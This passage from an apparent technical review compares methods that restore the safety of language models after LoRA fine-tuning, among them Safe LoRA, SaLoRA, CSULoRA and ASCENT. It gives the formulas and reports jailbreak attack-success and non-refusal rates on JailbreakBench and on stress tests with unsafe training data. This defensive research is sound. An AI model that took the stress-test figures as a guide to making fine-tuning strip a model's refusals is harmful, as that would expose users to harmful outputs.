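For example, with $\lambda = 12$ and $w_i = 0.5$, a harmful movement of −2 becomes −0.5, while a helpful movement of 2 stays the same. Sixteen steps was the longest interval tested that kept the similarity between the old and new components at 0.8 or higher for every combination of four hosts and four tasks.

The effect of each part is clearest on Llama-3.1-8B trained to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, that got a harmful answer.

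| Training | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 24.0% |
| Plain LoRA | 94.0% | 39.0% |
| With safety updates | 91.0% | 17.0% |
| With corrected task updates as well | 94.4% | 7.5% |
| With recalibration as well (ASCENT) | 95.0% | 2.5% |

Most of the fall came from the safety updates. These are a form of safety training, so ASCENT does more than preserve the host's behaviour, and the result is unsurprisingly safer than the host. The main results cover attack success and task scores, which would not show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

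### Projecting a finished module

A developer may already have a trained module, or may have downloaded one. Safe LoRA corrects such a module without data or further training. For each layer it takes the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights,

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}},$$

and builds from it a matrix that projects onto the directions in which alignment changed the layer's output:

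$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

It then compares the module's update with its projection. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, the projection replaces the update:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow \hat{C}\,\Delta W \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{\langle \Delta W, \hat{C}\,\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|\hat{C}\,\Delta W\|} < \tau.$$

In a two-dimensional example, $V$ is the single column $(1, 0)$, so projecting a vector sets its second number to zero, and $\tau$ is 0.5. One layer has the update $(3, 4)$. Its projection is $(3, 0)$ and the similarity between the two is 3/5, or 0.6, so the rule leaves the update unchanged. Another layer has the update $(1, 3)$. The similarity is $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32, so the rule replaces the update with its projection, $(1, 0)$. The first layer keeps a component of 4 perpendicular to the alignment direction, while the second loses a component of 3,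 because the test depends on an update's angle and not its size.

Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies along its chosen directions and discards the rest, while SaLoRA does the opposite with its own directions. The two methods choose their directions differently, so this isn't a contradiction. But if both succeed, the reason can't simply be that updates along "safety directions" are good, or that they are bad.

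If $V$ is square and invertible, then $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix, the projection changes nothing, and no layer falls below the threshold. A difference between two trained weight matrices will usually be invertible. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that the exact formula worked, perhaps because of rounding errors in the inverse.

The method's default is a faster formula, $C = VV^\top/\|V\|$, where $\|V\|$ is the norm of $V$. It gives the same result as the exact formula in the example above, but in general it isn't a projection. It multiplies the update along each of $V$'s output directions by $s_i^2/\|V\|$, where $s_i$ is that direction's singular value. If all the singular values are below 1, this shrinks the update in every direction. In a layer that alignment barely changed, the formula may nearly delete the update.

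On the Alpaca run described earlier, Safe LoRA reduced the non-refusal rate from 86.67% to 6.67% and raised the score on a test of general conversation from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. The initial 86.67% is much higher than the 23.7% that Li and colleagues measured for the same model and dataset. Training settings differed, and Hsu and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a failure. GPT-4 rated the replies' harmfulness at only 2.25 on average on a 1-to-5 scale, so many of those failures can't have been very harmful.

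The Alpaca results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were left out because non-refusal had risen by only about 3 points at a sensible learning rate. After benign training on dialogue summaries, Safe LoRA lowered the model's non-refusal rate from 7.27% to 6.97%, and the summaries got slightly worse.

### Pruning, shrinking and adding

*Safe Pruning LoRA*, by Ao, Dong and colleagues, deletes the module from the ten most suspicious layers, those whose updates are farthest from their projections. The method standardises the distances first, but it uses the same mean and spread for every layer, so the ranking doesn't change. In the two-dimensional example, the update $(3, 4)$ is at distance 4 from its projection and the other update is at distance 3. Pruning would therefore remove $(3, 4)$ first, although Safe LoRA leaves it alone and corrects the other.

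Both choices seemed to work. On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on benign Alpaca data, non-refusal was 25.23% with plain LoRA, 7.43% with Safe LoRA and 4.61% with pruning, and answer quality was about the same. The two rules can pick different layers yet gave similar results, so weakening the module may matter more than finding the layers responsible for the harm. The results need some caution, however, because the table lists the pruned model's average harmfulness as 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1.

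Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replace the yes-or-no decision with gradual shrinkage:

1. Compute $V$ as in Safe LoRA, and find the main input and output directions that account for 95% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries). Limiting the directions in this way avoids the problem of an invertible $V$.
2. Split the module's update into four blocks: the part inside both sets of directions, the part inside only the input set, the part inside only the output set, and the part outside both.
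3. Keep the block inside both sets, and multiply every other block $b$ by $1/(1+\lambda_b)$, where

$$\lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{both}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

and $E$ is the energy of a block.

4. Find the closest matrix with the module's original rank, and save it as an ordinary LoRA module.

Suppose the block inside both sets has an energy of 10, the two mixed blocks have 20 each, and the outside block has 50. The denominator is 15, so the mixed blocks keep 43% of their strength and the outside block keeps 23%. Even an update that lies entirely outside both sets would keep about 5%. The developer has no threshold to choose, which is an advantage over Safe LoRA. *SafeMERGE* (2025), whose rival method merges selected layers with those of a safer model, had to search for Safe LoRA's threshold between 0.1 and 1.0.

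A developer can also leave the task module unchanged and add a second module, or a set of weight changes, trained for safety. This looks promising because Mou and colleagues found that refusal modules barely overlap with the main directions of the host's weights. The two modules could still interfere with each other, though, because a task module can also point in directions that the host hardly uses. The strength of the addition matters too, as it did when researchers merged control modules.

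### What other teams found

Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran the most informative independent test, comparing Safe LoRA with plain LoRA on four hosts and four tasks. They report the checkpoint with the best task accuracy for plain LoRA, and both the safest and the most accurate checkpoints for Safe LoRA. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the harmfulness rate.

| Host and task | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
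|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 68.46 / 6.93% | 49.73 / 2.50% | 67.78 / 3.18% |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 74.07 / 3.62% | 67.73 / 3.29% | 69.93 / 6.72% |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 76.80 / 7.03% | 70.96 / 5.11% | 81.58 / 5.86% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 77.73 / 5.71% | 67.80 / 6.57% | 75.93 / 9.74% |

In the first row, the results depend heavily on the choice of checkpoint. The safest version of Llama-8B lost almost all of its gain in maths, falling close to the 45.94 that the host scored before training. The most accurate version lost less than a point of accuracy, and its harmful replies fell from about 128 to 59 out of 1,840. On Qwen-8B with Science10k, both versions were less safe and less accurate than plain LoRA.

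The safest Safe LoRA checkpoint was less harmful than plain LoRA in 15 of the 16 combinations. This comparison favours Safe LoRA, because its checkpoint was chosen from many for having the lowest harmfulness rate, while the plain LoRA checkpoint was chosen for accuracy. When both methods used their most accurate checkpoints, as a developer probably would, Safe LoRA was safer in 11 cases and less safe in 5, though a couple of these differences were negligible. The largest improvements were on Qwen models trained on ARC, where the judge had trouble with one-letter replies, so part of that gain may come from the models giving coherent answers again.

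Other independent results come from papers that propose rival methods and so have an interest in the outcome. Qi and colleagues tested Safe LoRA and SaLoRA in all 16 of their settings, and neither method brought attack success below the original host model's rate in any of them. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on news topics, attack success rose from 24% to 39% with plain LoRA, to 33.5% with Safe LoRA and to 38% with SaLoRA. SaLoRA did far better in its own paper, where the safety data and the test prompts came from the same collection.

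Marchenko Breneur and colleagues planned to study benign data but found its effect on safety inconsistent across datasets and settings. They instead used a stress test with some unsafe training examples. They counted any reply without a recognised refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.69% | 2.50% |
| Plain LoRA | 60.58% | 48.85% |
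| Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 4.04% |
| Layer pruning | 52.31% | 50.19% |
| SaLoRA | 40.58% | 54.62% |
| Added safety vector (RESTA) | 5.19% | 6.54% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 1.35% |

At a threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA nearly restored safety in one host model but had no effect on the other. Adding a safety vector worked on both, but left them worse at following instructions than they were before fine-tuning. The other methods ran at default settings, and SaLoRA had only 64 safety examples instead of about 300, so they may be capable of better results. CSULoRA's figures come from a single training run per host model, and no other team appears to have tested it.

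In the SaLoRA paper, Li and colleagues tested self-reminder, a simple method that adds to each prompt a written reminder to be responsible. On Llama-2-chat-7B with a rank-16 module, it reduced harmfulness from 23.7% to 11.7%, while Safe LoRA reduced it to 15.7%. Self-reminder was less effective than Safe LoRA on Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Combining it with SaLoRA gave the lowest harmfulness rates on all four models.

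Fine-tuning sometimes causes no loss of safety that needs repair. In a benign fine-tuning test from a survey published in May 2026, the model refused 82% of harmful requests before training, 95% after training with plain LoRA, and 99% after training with SaLoRA. Comparing only the original model with the SaLoRA model would suggest that SaLoRA added 17 points, but 13 of those points also appeared with plain LoRA.

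Most of these papers also leave out an obvious comparison with plain scaling. A developer can multiply a finished module by a number below 1, which moves the model back towards its host without further training. Several remedies also shrink the update, but their main results don't show whether they keep more task accuracy than plain scaling would at the same level of safety.

### What the remedies need, and what nobody has tested

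The practical requirements differ more clearly than the results do.

| Remedy | Raw pretrained weights | Safety data | Extra work | Host families tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | No | Yes | Slightly longer training | Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
| Safety-token penalty | No | No | Training a third slower | Llama |
| SaLoRA | No | About 300 examples | Minutes before training | Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral |
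| AsFT | Yes | No | A penalty at every step | Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
| ASCENT | No | Harmful prompts and a judge | New gradients every 16 steps | Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
| Safe LoRA | Yes | No | A short correction afterwards | Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral |
| Layer pruning | Yes | No | A short correction afterwards | Llama, Gemma |
| CSULoRA | Yes | No | A short correction afterwards | Llama, Gemma |

Methods that use the raw pretrained weights can't be applied when the host's developer released only the instruction-tuned version. For this case, Yang and colleagues offer a variant of AsFT that uses harmful data to find the directions to avoid. The difference between the pretrained and instruction-tuned weights is also a crude guide to safety, because it includes everything the host learned in becoming an assistant, such as how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Marchenko Breneur and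 colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a practical correction with no formal guarantee.

None of the seven papers behind the methods named in the table reports testing a module that controls an attribute of generated text. In the closest experiments, those on sentiment and news topics in *AsFT* and *ASCENT*, the model only classifies existing text. Writing text with a given sentiment or topic involves longer and more varied output, and the side effects on refusal could also differ.

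The seven papers also don't test prompt-based modules. They all use LoRA, and two also try full fine-tuning. Safe LoRA, SaLoRA, AsFT, ASCENT, pruning and CSULoRA all operate on an update to a weight matrix, but a prefix or soft prompt has no such update. Using them with a prefix would require redesigning them around the trained keys and values.

Safety examples and the token penalty need only the model's output, so in principle they should work with any module, but control tasks would complicate their use. A developer who trains a positive and a negative prefix against each other would have to give both the same safety examples, or refusal would become one of the differences between them. Holding the logit of "I" in place could interfere with a module meant to write in the first person. If the target is a strict length or a cheerful tone, the safe replies should match it, since otherwise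 each safety example would teach the module to miss its target.
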